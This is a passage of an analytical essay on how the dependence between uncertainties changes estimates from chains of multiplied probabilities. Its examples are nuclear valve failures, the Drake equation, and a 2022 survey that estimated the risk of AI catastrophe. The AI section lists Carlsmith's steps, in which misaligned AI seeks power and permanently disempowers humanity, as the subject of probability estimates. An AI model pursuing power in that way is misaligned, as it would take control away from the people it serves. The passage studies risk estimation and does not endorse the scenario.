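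But they treat the imprecision as a feature of what experts say. More questions will bring out an exact belief if the expert has one. Otherwise, the questions may create one, and the answers will depend on how someone asks them.

An interviewer can test for this by asking an expert how likely a step is to happen, asking a month later how likely it is to fail, and checking whether the answers agree. The interviewer could also show the expert what a fitted curve implies. For example, a log-uniform distribution between 10% and 100% makes the true value as likely to be between 10% and 18% as between 56% and 100%. If this surprises the expert, the distribution doesn't represent her belief. An expert who accepts the implication might still not accept that lowering the floor to 0.1% should cut her mean estimate from 39% to 14%.

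Statisticians disagree about how far people can pass such tests. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) value elicitation for bringing statisticians closer to the experts they work with, but note that sceptics think it can't, or perhaps shouldn't, be done. O'Hagan recommends that interviewers follow an established protocol, because experts are prone to biases when they judge probabilities. A protocol can make the answers less biased and easier for others to check, but it can't give experts knowledge they lack, and someone with no idea whether leaders would escalate can still complete the form.

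Asking for one distribution per step also leaves out how the steps' uncertainties are related. O'Hagan says that eliciting a joint distribution for several uncertain quantities is a challenge for all the leading protocols. An analyst can interview experts carefully about each of the four steps and still multiply independent draws because nobody asked about dependence between them.

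## Whether the uncertainties about the steps are independent

An analyst who calls the steps of a chain independent may be making any of three claims:

1. The events are independent. Whether one step happens makes no difference to the probability of the next.
2. Her uncertainties are independent. If she learned the true value of one step probability, she wouldn't change her estimate of another.
3. An expert's errors are independent. If he put one step too low, that is no sign that he put the others too low.

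Suppose a burglar has to pick two locks of the same make. Opening the first does nothing to the second, so the two steps are independent for anyone who knows how good the make is. Someone who doesn't know should expect the second lock to be easy if the first is, so her uncertainties about the two are dependent. If the locks are of different makes, the quality of one may tell her nothing about the other. But her uncertainties can still be dependent if she asks one locksmith about both, because a locksmith who underrates burglars will give too low a chance for each lock.

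Conditional step probabilities settle only the first claim. An analyst who has set them up properly may still have to revise one if she learns that she or her expert was too optimistic about another.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call dependence between events "lower-level" and dependence between the uncertainties about their probabilities "upper-level". They demonstrated the first with a pressure tank that fails when certain combinations of its parts fail. The tank's failure probability is about 3 to 4 in 100,000 if the parts fail independently, and between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000 if nothing is known about how the failures relate. For the second, they took two events, one seen in 5 of 6 trials and the other in 16 of 20, and kept the events independent while changing the dependence between the uncertainties about their probabilities. This affected the result as much as changing the correlation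 between the events did. Analysts generally assume that these uncertainties are independent, and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues knew of little work on the problem.

### Dependence in the four-step example

If the four steps are still log-uniform between 10% and 100% but their uncertainties are completely dependent, one draw sets all four. If the first is 20%, they are all 20%, and the product is 0.16%. Across draws, the product is log-uniform from 0.01% to 100%. Its middle 90% runs from 0.016% to 63%, and its mean is 10.9%.

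The steps can also offset each other. Suppose the first two steps always multiply to 10%, so that if the first is 20%, the second is 50%, and the same holds for the third and fourth. Each step taken alone can still be log-uniform between 10% and 100%, but the product of all four is always exactly 1%.

| How the uncertainties relate | Middle 90% of the products | Mean | Chance of a product above 50% |
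| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High draws offset low ones exactly | 1% to 1% | 1% | none |
| Independent | 0.11% to 9.0% | 2.3% | 1 in 2,900 |
| Steps 1 and 2 move together, and so do 3 and 4, but the pairs are independent | 0.043% to 23% | 4.6% | 1 in 90 |
| Complete dependence | 0.016% to 63% | 10.9% | 1 in 13 |

All four rows use the same distribution for every step, so differences in how tightly the products cluster come only from the dependence the analyst assumes.

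The mean can't be outside the range from 1% to 10.9%:

1. The average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts relate, so the logarithms of the products always average out to the logarithm of 1%. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so the mean product is at least 1%.
2. For the upper end, consider two samples in which one step is 100% and then 10%, while another is 10% and then 100%. The two products are 10% each, which add up to 20%. Putting the high values together gives 100% and 1%, which add up to 101%. Any such swap raises the mean, so it is highest when all the high values are together.
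3. Using complete dependence in some samples and exact offsetting in the rest gives any mean in between.

With uniform steps, complete dependence gives a mean of 22%, compared with 9.2% under independence. The lowest possible mean is about 5%.

The chain rule also shows where the 10.9% comes from. Under complete dependence, each step that happens is evidence that all the step probabilities are high, and an analyst who uses 39% for every step ignores that evidence. She should start with 39% for the first step, then raise her probability to 55% for the second if the first happens, to 67% for the third if the second also happens, and to 75% for the fourth if the third does too. These four numbers multiply to 10.9%.

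Complete dependence can matter even if she thinks it is unlikely. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the uncertainties are independent and a 10% chance that they are completely dependent. Her mean rises only from 2.3% to 3.2%, but the chance that the product exceeds 50% rises from 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 130, and nearly all of that chance comes from the dependent case.

Dependence also undoes the square-root law. The law relied on the cross terms 2d₁d₂ averaging to zero, which they don't do if high draws tend to come together. If the logarithms of any two step probabilities have the correlation r, the variance of the logarithm of the product is

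(nw²/12) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of steps and w is the width of each step's range in orders of magnitude. For four steps, a correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.80 orders of magnitude. The effect is larger in long chains. With 100 independent steps, the standard deviation is 2.9% of the interval's width, and with a correlation of only 0.1 it is 9.5%. Adding more steps then hardly narrows the sampled range relative to the interval, because it never falls below √(r/12) of the interval's width, or 9.1% here.

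How much the mean changes depends on how uncertain the steps are:

| Limits of each of four log-uniform steps | Mean if independent | Mean under complete dependence | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 60% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 1.1 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.38% | 0.97% | 2.5 |
| 10% to 100% | 2.3% | 10.9% | 4.7 |
| 1% to 100% | 0.21% | 5.4% | 25 |
| 0.1% to 100% | 0.044% | 3.6% | 83 |

An analyst who knows each step to within ten percentage points or so can assume independence without much harm. Dependence also reduces the problem of the less informed analyst whose low floor gave her a low estimate, as the last three rows show. Lowering the floor from 10% to 0.1% cuts the mean about fiftyfold if the uncertainties are independent, but only threefold if they are completely dependent. Splitting a step also does less harm under dependence. The product of two completely dependent steps, each log-uniform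 between 10% and 100%, has the same distribution as one step that is log-uniform between 1% and 100%.

### Two valves and one set of records

Suppose a safety system in a nuclear plant fails only if two valves of the same type both fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both valves from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low by the same amount for the other. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan described this dependence in 1981, and nuclear engineers now call it the state-of-knowledge correlation.

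Let X be the unknown failure probability of a valve of this type. If nothing else links the valves, both fail with probability X², and

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

An analyst who draws the two probabilities independently gets only the first term on the right. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) work through this case with Apostolakis and Kaplan's numbers in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment). The mean of X is 0.0015, which squared is 2.25 in a million, but the mean of X² is 6 in a million. Independent draws therefore give a mean 2.7 times too low and a standard deviation about seven times too low.

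Drouin and colleagues wrote *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their 2017 revision is still the latest listed on the NRC's web page for the guidance, which was last updated in August 2026. They tell analysts to group components whose failure probabilities come from the same data. In each run of the simulation, analysts should draw one value for each group and use it for every component in the group. Most of the NRC's acceptance guidelines concern the mean risk, so an error in the mean could affect a decision.

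They also warn against confusing this with common-cause failure, where one event, such as a flood, disables several components. Two valves on opposite sides of the country might never fail for the same reason, but if their estimates come from the same records, errors in those records affect both estimates. Modelling one kind of dependence does not account for the other.

Plant models contain so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard any whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. If they wrongly treat the uncertainties as independent when estimating these frequencies, they may discard combinations that are above the cut-off.

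The correlation often has little effect on the estimate for a whole plant. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several plant models. But it can matter a lot for particular accidents, such as those where several valves rupture at once.

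The effect grows quickly with the uncertainty of each estimate and with the number of components that share data. For lognormal distributions, assuming independence makes the mean too low by a factor of exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2), where n is the number of components and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

| 95th percentile ÷ median | Factor for two components | Factor for three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
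| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | about 360 |

This explains how a plant's total can be nearly right. EPRI calculated that if the first ratio is 3, two linked components change the total risk by less than 10% as long as such pairs account for less than about 18% of it. (The factor of 1.6 is 1.56 before rounding, and 18% of the extra 0.56 is about 10%.) A plant model adds up many combinations of failures, most of which may not contain two components with shared data. A catastrophe chain is a single combination, so if its steps share a source of error, no other combinations dilute the effect.

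The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, dealt with a similar problem with dependence between the events themselves. When it was unclear how closely two failures were linked, the study calculated the probability of both as if they were independent and again as if they were as closely linked as possible, then took the geometric mean. For two pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000, the extremes are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so the rule gives about 1 in 32,000.

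Critics called this square-root bounding rule arbitrary, and I think they were right. Nothing about two pumps makes the truth lie halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale. The lower extreme isn't a true limit either, since the Fréchet inequalities allow two unlikely failures never to coincide. An analyst could apply the same rule to the means of 2.3% and 10.9% in the four-step example and report 5%, with no better justification.

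### What a correlation coefficient leaves out

When an analyst doesn't know how her uncertainties relate, trying every correlation from −1 to 1 and reporting the range of results doesn't work in general. Ferson pointed this out in 1996, after several risk analysts had recommended the method.

His problem about whether the product of two lognormal quantities exceeds 14 shows how much varying only the correlation can miss. The probability was 6.5% under independence and anywhere from 0% to 25% under unknown dependence. If the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution, changing the correlation from −1 to 1 moves the probability only from about 0.03% to about 13%, about half of that range.

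The rest comes from how the values of the two quantities can be paired. Since 2.32 × 6.03 is 14, the product can exceed 14 only if the first quantity is above 2.32, which has a probability of about 7%, or the second is above 6.03, which has a probability of about 17%. The probability that the product exceeds 14 is therefore at most about 24%, which is close to Ferson's upper limit. It reaches about 24% if the highest 24% of the values of each quantity are paired in opposite order, so that the very highest value of one comes with a moderately high value of the other. Nearly all of these products are then a little above 14.

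In that arrangement the two quantities are high on the same occasions, but within those occasions one rises as the other falls. A correlation coefficient measures the strength of a straight-line relationship with a single number, so it can't describe both patterns. In an example with two events, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also found that the bounds for unknown dependence were wider than the range they got by varying the correlation in a joint bell curve.

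Two quantities can have zero correlation without being independent, and in a chain of three or more steps this can change the mean. Suppose each of three step probabilities is equally likely to be 10% or 100%. If they are independent, the mean product is 55% × 55% × 55%, or about 17%. Now suppose the number of steps at 10% is always even, so it is either zero or two, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. Knowing one step's value doesn't help predict either of the others, so every pair is independent and every correlation is zero. But the products are 100%, 1%, 1% and 1%, with a mean of about 26%. If the number at 10% is always odd, the mean is about 7.5%. An analyst who checked only the correlation between each pair of steps couldn't tell these cases apart.

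Ferson's warning that the true risk may be well above the simulated risk therefore applies even if the analyst has measured the correlation and included it in her simulation.

### Two forecasters and six steps

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of each step in a six-step chain. One gives every step 10%, for an overall probability of one in a million, and the other gives every step 99%, for an overall probability of 94%. An analyst trusts them equally and wants a single probability.

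She could average their totals, which gives 47%. Or she could build each sample by choosing one of the two answers at random for each step. Each step then has a mean of 54.5%, and the product of the six steps has a mean of about 2.6%. Both methods use the same twelve numbers, but the first result is 18 times the second.

The first method assumes that one forecaster is right at every step and the other wrong. The second assumes that, at each step separately, the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. This gives 64 combinations of answers, and the only one that takes all six from the second forecaster accounts for more than half of the 2.6%. Of the others, six have a product of 9.5%, and the remaining 57 are below 1%.

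The forecasters' six disagreements are probably related, because people who differ this much on every step usually have different pictures of how the whole thing works. If the first step turns out to be much less likely than the second forecaster thought, the analyst should trust him less on the other five. Mixing the answers step by step leaves out this adjustment. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them is right about every step, and mixes their answers otherwise, her estimate rises from 2.6% to about 7%.

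Mixing doesn't always lower the estimate. Suppose the first forecaster gives 10% to the first three steps and 99% to the last three, and the second does the reverse. Both have a total of about 0.1%, and so does their average. But each step still has one answer of 10% and one of 99%, so mixing step by step gives 2.6% again, far above what either forecaster believes. An analyst who receives only the list of answers for each step, without knowing who gave which, can't tell whether the average of the forecasters' totals is 47% or 0.1%.

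The analyst can therefore partly check the third claim, about experts' errors. If she has each person's full set of answers, she can see whether people who answer high on one step also answer high on the others. She can learn from this how their disagreements on different steps are related, but she can't detect errors that all the experts share, since these don't affect the differences between their answers.

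### What would make the steps rise together

In Hellman's Cuban chain, the last two steps would both be more likely if leaders take more risks under pressure than we suppose, if the two governments communicate poorly, or if officers can fire weapons without permission. Some of these facts also affect the second step, because a government that misreads its opponent is more likely to turn an incident into a crisis.

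The uncertainties about two steps can be dependent because the analyst used the same sources for both, even if the steps themselves are unrelated. For example, someone might estimate the fourth step from the opinions of the same veterans of 1962 that Hellman relied on for the third. If those veterans tended to play down the danger, perhaps because they had helped manage it, that would affect both estimates.

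Other dependencies move the step probabilities in opposite directions. Hellman estimated 6% a year for the first step and one third for the second from the same three potential triggers, one of which led to a major crisis. If a historian found three more triggers that did not lead to a major crisis, the first estimate would double to 12% a year and the second would halve to one sixth. The product would still be 2% a year, because there would still be only one crisis. Drawing the two probabilities independently would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about their product.

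The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about the whole chain, and it also makes the uncertainties about the steps dependent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 100%, and the uncertainties start out independent. If the catastrophe then fails to happen on an occasion when it could have, the two probabilities can't both be 100%, so if the analyst learns that one of them is 100%, she knows that the other is 10%.

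A catastrophe chain can contain both positive and negative dependence between steps, so assuming independence can bias the estimate in either direction. But facts about people and institutions tend to affect several steps in the same direction, while negative dependence of the kind in the trigger example arises only when there are data about the combined steps. Analysts rarely have such data for the later steps, so positive dependence seems the better guess there. If that guess is right, a mean calculated under independence is too low.

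### When separate evidence justifies independence

Independence is a reasonable assumption when the analyst's estimates come from separate evidence. In the NRC's guidance, valves whose failure rates come from one data set belong to one group, and valves with their own data belong to another. Draws for different groups can be independent even if the valves look alike. EPRI expects the state-of-knowledge correlation to shrink as plants collect data on particular uses of a component, because fewer estimates then rely on the same records.

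The uncertainties can be independent for some steps in a chain and not for others. Suppose one step is the failure of a warning satellite, estimated from launch and test records, and another is a commander's decision to trust the warning, estimated from exercises. If different people kept the records for different purposes, we learn almost nothing about the commander from an error in the satellite's failure rate, so the analyst can draw the two probabilities independently. If a third step, a national leader's decision, is also estimated from those exercises, the analyst should link it to the commander's step and still draw the satellite's probability independently.

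The uncertainties about two steps may be dependent even when the evidence comes from separate documents. Two experts may have learned from the same textbook, and two historical records may both cover a period when governments were unusually careful. To check for dependence, the analyst can ask whether she would raise her estimate of one step's probability if she learned that another's was at the top of its range. If so, the two are dependent, and she can say roughly how much she would raise it. If she would leave it unchanged, she should be able to say why the evidence for one has no bearing on the other.

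It is harder to tell whether the uncertainties are independent when the estimator has no data, as in the four-step example. She knows only that each step's probability is between 10% and 100%, so she has no evidence that her uncertainties are linked or that they are separate. But the four steps are part of the same crisis, so she may well be ignorant of all four for the same reason.

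## Two published uses of sampling: the Drake equation and AI catastrophe

Two published studies sampled the uncertain quantities in a chain independently and drew conclusions from the distribution of the products. Sandberg and colleagues did this in 2018 for the number of civilizations in our galaxy, and Bates, a health economist, borrowed their method in 2022 for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Assuming independence only slightly weakens the first result but considerably weakens the second. The second also has a problem of its own, because the probability of a single catastrophe depends on the distribution differently than the probability of an empty galaxy does.

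### What the Drake equation multiplies

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilizations, yet we have seen no sign of any. People call this the Fermi paradox.

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for N, the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies seven factors: the number of stars that form per year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, the fraction of those where intelligence develops, the fraction of those whose inhabitants become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. The product of the first six is the number of new detectable civilizations per year.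 If one appears every 100 years and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, there are about 100 at any time.

The first and last factors aren't probabilities and can be far above 1, so N can be in the millions. Prantzos (2013) recounts in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* that two astronomers in the early 1960s estimated N at one million and two million, while others estimated fewer than 100. He thought estimating N this way was rather meaningless, with or without statistics, because observers could measure only the first three factors and had only just begun measuring the second and third.

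So Prantzos, as in interval propagation, put no distribution on the other four factors. He multiplied the first three to get an optimistic 0.1 habitable planets per year, then mapped N for different values of the rest. If civilizations stay detectable for 10,000 years, N is 1,000 if every habitable planet produces one and 1 if only one planet in a thousand does.

### Mixing estimates from different papers

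Sandberg and colleagues asked how surprised we should be to find ourselves alone. In their toy case with nine uniformly distributed factors, a galaxy has 100 inhabited stars on average but is empty a fifth of the time. They then applied the same idea to the Drake equation in two ways.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first collects dozens of published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, along with published values for each factor in the Drake equation. The estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The paper then builds synthetic estimates by picking one published value for each of the seven factors at random, regardless of who proposed it, and multiplying them. The chance that the galaxy is empty is about e^−N. For an N of 100 that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and 64% of the published estimates exceed 100, so anyone who believes one of those should be baffled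 that we see no other civilizations.

The synthetic estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, have a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of them are below 1. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats that 30% as the probability that we are alone in the galaxy, since averaging e^−N over the synthetic estimates changes the answer by only about 1%. Repeating the exercise on random re-selections of the published values, to check that a few odd papers weren't responsible, gave a range of 27% to 52%.

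Mixing the papers widened the range here. The published totals cover 11 orders of magnitude, while the synthetic ones have a low tail of more than 30. This is probably partly because authors disagree about where to count an obstacle. Someone who thinks Earth is a rare kind of planet may put the number of habitable planets per star below one in a trillion and consider life likely on those few. Someone else may call every rocky planet at the right distance habitable and treat the origin of life as the only difficult step. A synthetic estimate can combine the first author's number for planets with the second author's odds for life, and so count the same obstacle twice.

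Dependence in the other direction is also plausible. Sandberg and colleagues mention the common complaint that results depend on whether an author is an optimist or a pessimist. A pessimist may well choose low values for several factors at once. Their 30% figure doesn't account for either kind of dependence.

### One factor decides the result

For the second method they wrote down their own distributions. The means in the last column follow from the distributions.

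| Factor | Distribution | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 21 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per such star | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Fraction of those where life starts | very wide, described below | 0.5 |
| Fraction of those with intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Fraction of those detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.21 |
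| Years detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 540 million |

The means multiply to about 28 million, and the simulation gave a mean N of 27 million, as expected when the factors are independent. But the median N was only 0.32, and 52% of the draws were below 1.

The factor for the origin of life accounts for almost all of this. Let λ be the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet, so the chance that it starts at least once is 1 − e^−λ. Sandberg and colleagues gave λ a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They think we don't know the time available to within a factor of 1,000, or the volume of suitable chemicals to within 20 orders of magnitude. They are even less sure of the reaction rate, because a random search for a working molecule takes exponentially longer as the molecule gets bigger. They took 200 orders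 of magnitude as a cautious estimate of the total uncertainty.

The 52% can be rebuilt without a simulation:

1. In half of the draws λ is above 1. Life then starts on most habitable planets, and the other six factors bring N below 1 about a tenth of the time. That contributes 5%.
2. In the other half λ is below 1. Only about 8% of all draws have λ between one ten-billionth and 1, because the distribution is so wide. In the remaining 42%, life is so rare that the galaxy is almost always empty. Altogether this half contributes 47%.

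The 52% therefore reflects little more than the belief that life has about an even chance of being extremely rare. The paper acknowledges that the right centre for λ is unknown, and says it uses a high median to make its own argument harder. Raising the median by another ten orders of magnitude would move only about 8% of the probability from below 1 to above 1. With the other six factors set to the most optimistic published values, 41% of the draws were still below 1.

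Prantzos's complaint applies here too, since nobody had measured the last four factors in 2018 either. But the paper claims only that what we know is compatible with an empty galaxy, and anyone who can't say whether life is common or extremely rare has to accept that. Sampling was useful mainly for showing that the point estimates had left out this uncertainty.

### Dependence between the Drake factors

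The 2018 paper treats the factors as uncorrelated. In a footnote, it credits Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel with showing that enough correlation would affect the Great Filter argument. The Great Filter is a supposed step between dead matter and a visible civilization that almost nothing gets past, and it might still lie ahead of us. Sandberg and colleagues found a modest effect when they tested two sources of correlation: life spreading from one planet to another, and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets at once.

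Both of these link events at different places. Our uncertainties about the factors could also be linked, for example by a general tendency to overrate how easily complicated things arise. We can use the paper's distributions to see how much that would matter. Suppose the distribution for λ stays as it is and independent of the rest, and the other six factors are completely dependent, so that they are all high or all low together. Their product is then log-uniform between 0.00001 and a trillion.

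| | Other six factors independent | Other six completely dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of draws with N below 1 | 52% | about 61% |
| Mean N | 27 million | about 13 billion |

The mean rises almost 500-fold, but the chance that we are alone rises by only 9 percentage points. Assuming independence did little harm here because the question was whether the galaxy is empty and because one factor was far more uncertain than the others.

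They also updated the estimate to account for the lack of any detected aliens. The result depends on how much weight we give to different searches. Finding nothing around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%, while the absence of any civilization that has spread across the galaxy raises it to 99.6%. In every version, the update mostly lowers the most uncertain factor, the fraction of planets with life. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and the median number of years that civilizations stay detectable falls by a factor of 2 at most. The lack of detections is therefore weak evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues say this conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the factors in our past to less than 7 orders of magnitude.

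### A survey about AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its view of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

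Bates searched two online forums for models that broke this risk into steps with a probability for each. He found one, in a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into the same chain. Carlsmith's steps, all to happen by 2070, are:

1. People become able to build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation.
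2. They have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems that are aligned, meaning that they do what their makers intend, is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways their makers didn't intend and do enormous damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

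Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%. Bates dropped the first step, because the fund's question took AGI for granted. He also added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, because the fund was asking only about loss of control. Forty-two readers of websites that discuss AI risk filled in his survey, and 14 of them called themselves experts, at least marginally. These are their average answers:

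| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody orders the AI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
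| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The fifth step explains a little over half of the gap between the experts and the whole group, though Bates thought it explained almost all of it. If everyone had given the experts' answer to that step alone, the product would have been about 25%.

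These numbers are the 2022 opinions of people who had chosen to read about AI risk and answer a survey about it. They don't measure current opinion, but they are still a good test of the method.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates followed the first of the two methods for the Drake equation. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. His headline figure was the geometric mean of their odds, 1.6%. He wrote that the actual risk was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think.

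He presented the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the result of taking uncertainty into account, but two changes of average produced it:

1. The 18.7% multiplies the geometric mean of odds for each step. If each step's arithmetic mean is used instead, the product is 9.7%.
2. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 sampled products is also 9.7%, because sampling independent steps doesn't change the mean.
3. The geometric mean of odds of those same products is 1.6%.

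The first change lowers the result because most answers to the individual steps were above 50%, where the geometric mean of odds is usually higher than the arithmetic mean. For answers of 60% and 99%, the geometric mean of odds is 92% and the arithmetic mean is 79.5%. Most of the products are well below 50%, where the geometric mean of odds is usually lower. For 40% and 1%, it is 7.6%, and the arithmetic mean is 20.5%. Using the geometric mean of odds therefore raised the starting figure and lowered the final one.

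A commenter showed that the sampled distribution can't imply a probability of 1.6%. In the simulation, 7.6% of the products were above 35%, so the mean would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, even if all the others had been zero.

The choice of average also mattered for the contest, because 1.6% was below the fund's 3% threshold, while 9.7% was not far from the 15% it already believed. Bates acknowledged that the fund might prefer another average, and said he cared more about the distribution than about the 1.6%. In the comments he leaned towards the geometric mean of odds without insisting on it.

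He also accepted that almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%. He compared them to the astronomers before 2018, who nearly all expected many civilizations because they overlooked their own uncertainty. This comparison works if a catastrophe is analogous to an empty galaxy.

### An empty galaxy and a single catastrophe

Bates quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none, since that happens half the time.

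Suppose instead that the coin decides between a 0% and a 100% chance of a catastrophe. The average is 50%, and the catastrophe happens half the time. Here the average is exactly what we wanted to know. The two cases differ in how the outcome depends on the uncertain quantity:

- The chance of an empty galaxy is the mean of e^−N. Two distributions with the same mean N can give very different answers, because N can't make a galaxy more than full. Going from 100 civilizations to 100 million hardly changes the chance that there are none.
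- The chance of a catastrophe is, as in the collapse argument, simply the mean of p, the product of the step probabilities, because every extra percentage point of p counts equally.

Bates listed three features that made the AI question suitable for the method: the estimate is a product of conditional probabilities, the uncertainty often spans orders of magnitude, and one outcome is enormously different from all the others. The third is true of both questions, but it doesn't determine which property of the distribution matters.

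The spread would matter if the chain could happen more than once, as with repeated draws from one urn. Bates says a weakness of his model is that it assumes people only ever build one AGI, when containing one may not mean containing the next. An analyst who modelled several systems with the same unknown p would need the whole distribution, as the astronomers did.

### Respondents who were optimistic about several steps

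Mixing the answers of two forecasters can hide the fact that one of them is more worried at every step. Bates knew which answers came from the same person, so he could test for this, and a commenter suggested multiplying each person's own answers:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

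If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the two rows would be nearly the same, though not identical, because some respondents skipped questions. He concluded that assuming independence might be lowering his result by about 50%, and that an error of this size didn't invalidate the analysis when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. But the 50% is the effect on the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean, which is the probability to bet on, is almost 80% higher when each person's answers are kept together.

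He also found that ten people gave a total of 19 answers below 10%. The last column of the table shows what we would expect if those 19 answers had been spread at random across all respondents and questions.

| Answers below 10% from one person | Respondents | Expected at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 26 |
| One | 5 | 13 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

Three people gave at least three low answers, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Bates agreed that the survey contained some evidence of general optimism, but didn't think it was enough to change his conclusion.

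Mixing respondents' answers spreads the low ones across more estimates. Only 24% of the respondents gave any answer below 10%, but at least 37% of the synthetic estimates contain one. Since a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, all of those estimates are below 10%, including many whose other five answers came from very worried people.

He had also posted a table of the correlations between the answers to different steps. It showed more correlations than he would expect by chance, mostly positive, and most of them involved the alignment step. He argued that his result would hold even if he merged that step with another. A critic replied that he should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, since the steps are multiplied together. That is a fair point, because going from 1% to 5% changes a product much more than going from 91% to 95%.

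The commenter who suggested multiplying each person's own answers didn't claim that this is always better. It gives at most 42 products, one per respondent, while mixing answers across respondents gives up to 5.5 billion combinations. An analyst may want to remove the correlation between a person's answers if it exists only because some people are gloomy about everything, but she should keep it if the steps have common causes. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the gap between 9.7% and 17.3% remains.

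In one check, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's numbers by up to 1% and got roughly Carlsmith's result. This shows that the products spread out because of the wide disagreement in the survey, not because of a mistake in the spreadsheet. The check cannot test independence, because with ranges that narrow, dependent and independent draws give almost the same products.

### Removing the extreme answers

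Another commenter worried that a few careless or unusual respondents had too much influence. In an open survey, some people won't have thought much about the question or won't be comfortable with probabilities. Someone who gives extreme answers to three steps affects about 3 in 42 of the synthetic estimates, but only 1 in 42 of the estimates made by multiplying each respondent's own answers.

When Bates removed the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline estimate therefore depended heavily on those answers, and mostly on the low ones, since removing just the high answers can only lower it.

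He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked. After trimming, only the step about containing the AI still had answers that differed by an order of magnitude, but he doubted that people could know the other steps that well. He pointed out that in cancer research, a drug can look 50% better than its rivals after a clinical trial and still have a margin of error that includes being no better. He thought it a radical claim that we know nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe better than that.

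His reply is a reasonable defence of wide distributions, but the commenter was objecting to where the width came from, and a low answer from one of 42 volunteers is weak evidence that the true step probability might be that low. For the Drake equation, the authors could at least give reasons from chemistry for each part of their enormous range. Some of the survey's respondents briefly explained their numbers, but Bates didn't report the reasons for the 19 low answers.

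To get the headline, Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, because odds of zero or infinity would have made his average impossible to calculate. As he noted, this treats someone who said 99.9% as more certain than someone who said 100%. An arithmetic mean would have needed no such change.

### Routes the chain leaves out

Several commenters objected that the chain describes only one path to catastrophe. Some of its steps may not be necessary. One critic argued that people would build these systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, and that someone would try an unsafe design even if safe ones were easy to build. If so, a low probability for either step should hardly lower the total, but multiplying the steps together lowers the total in proportion.

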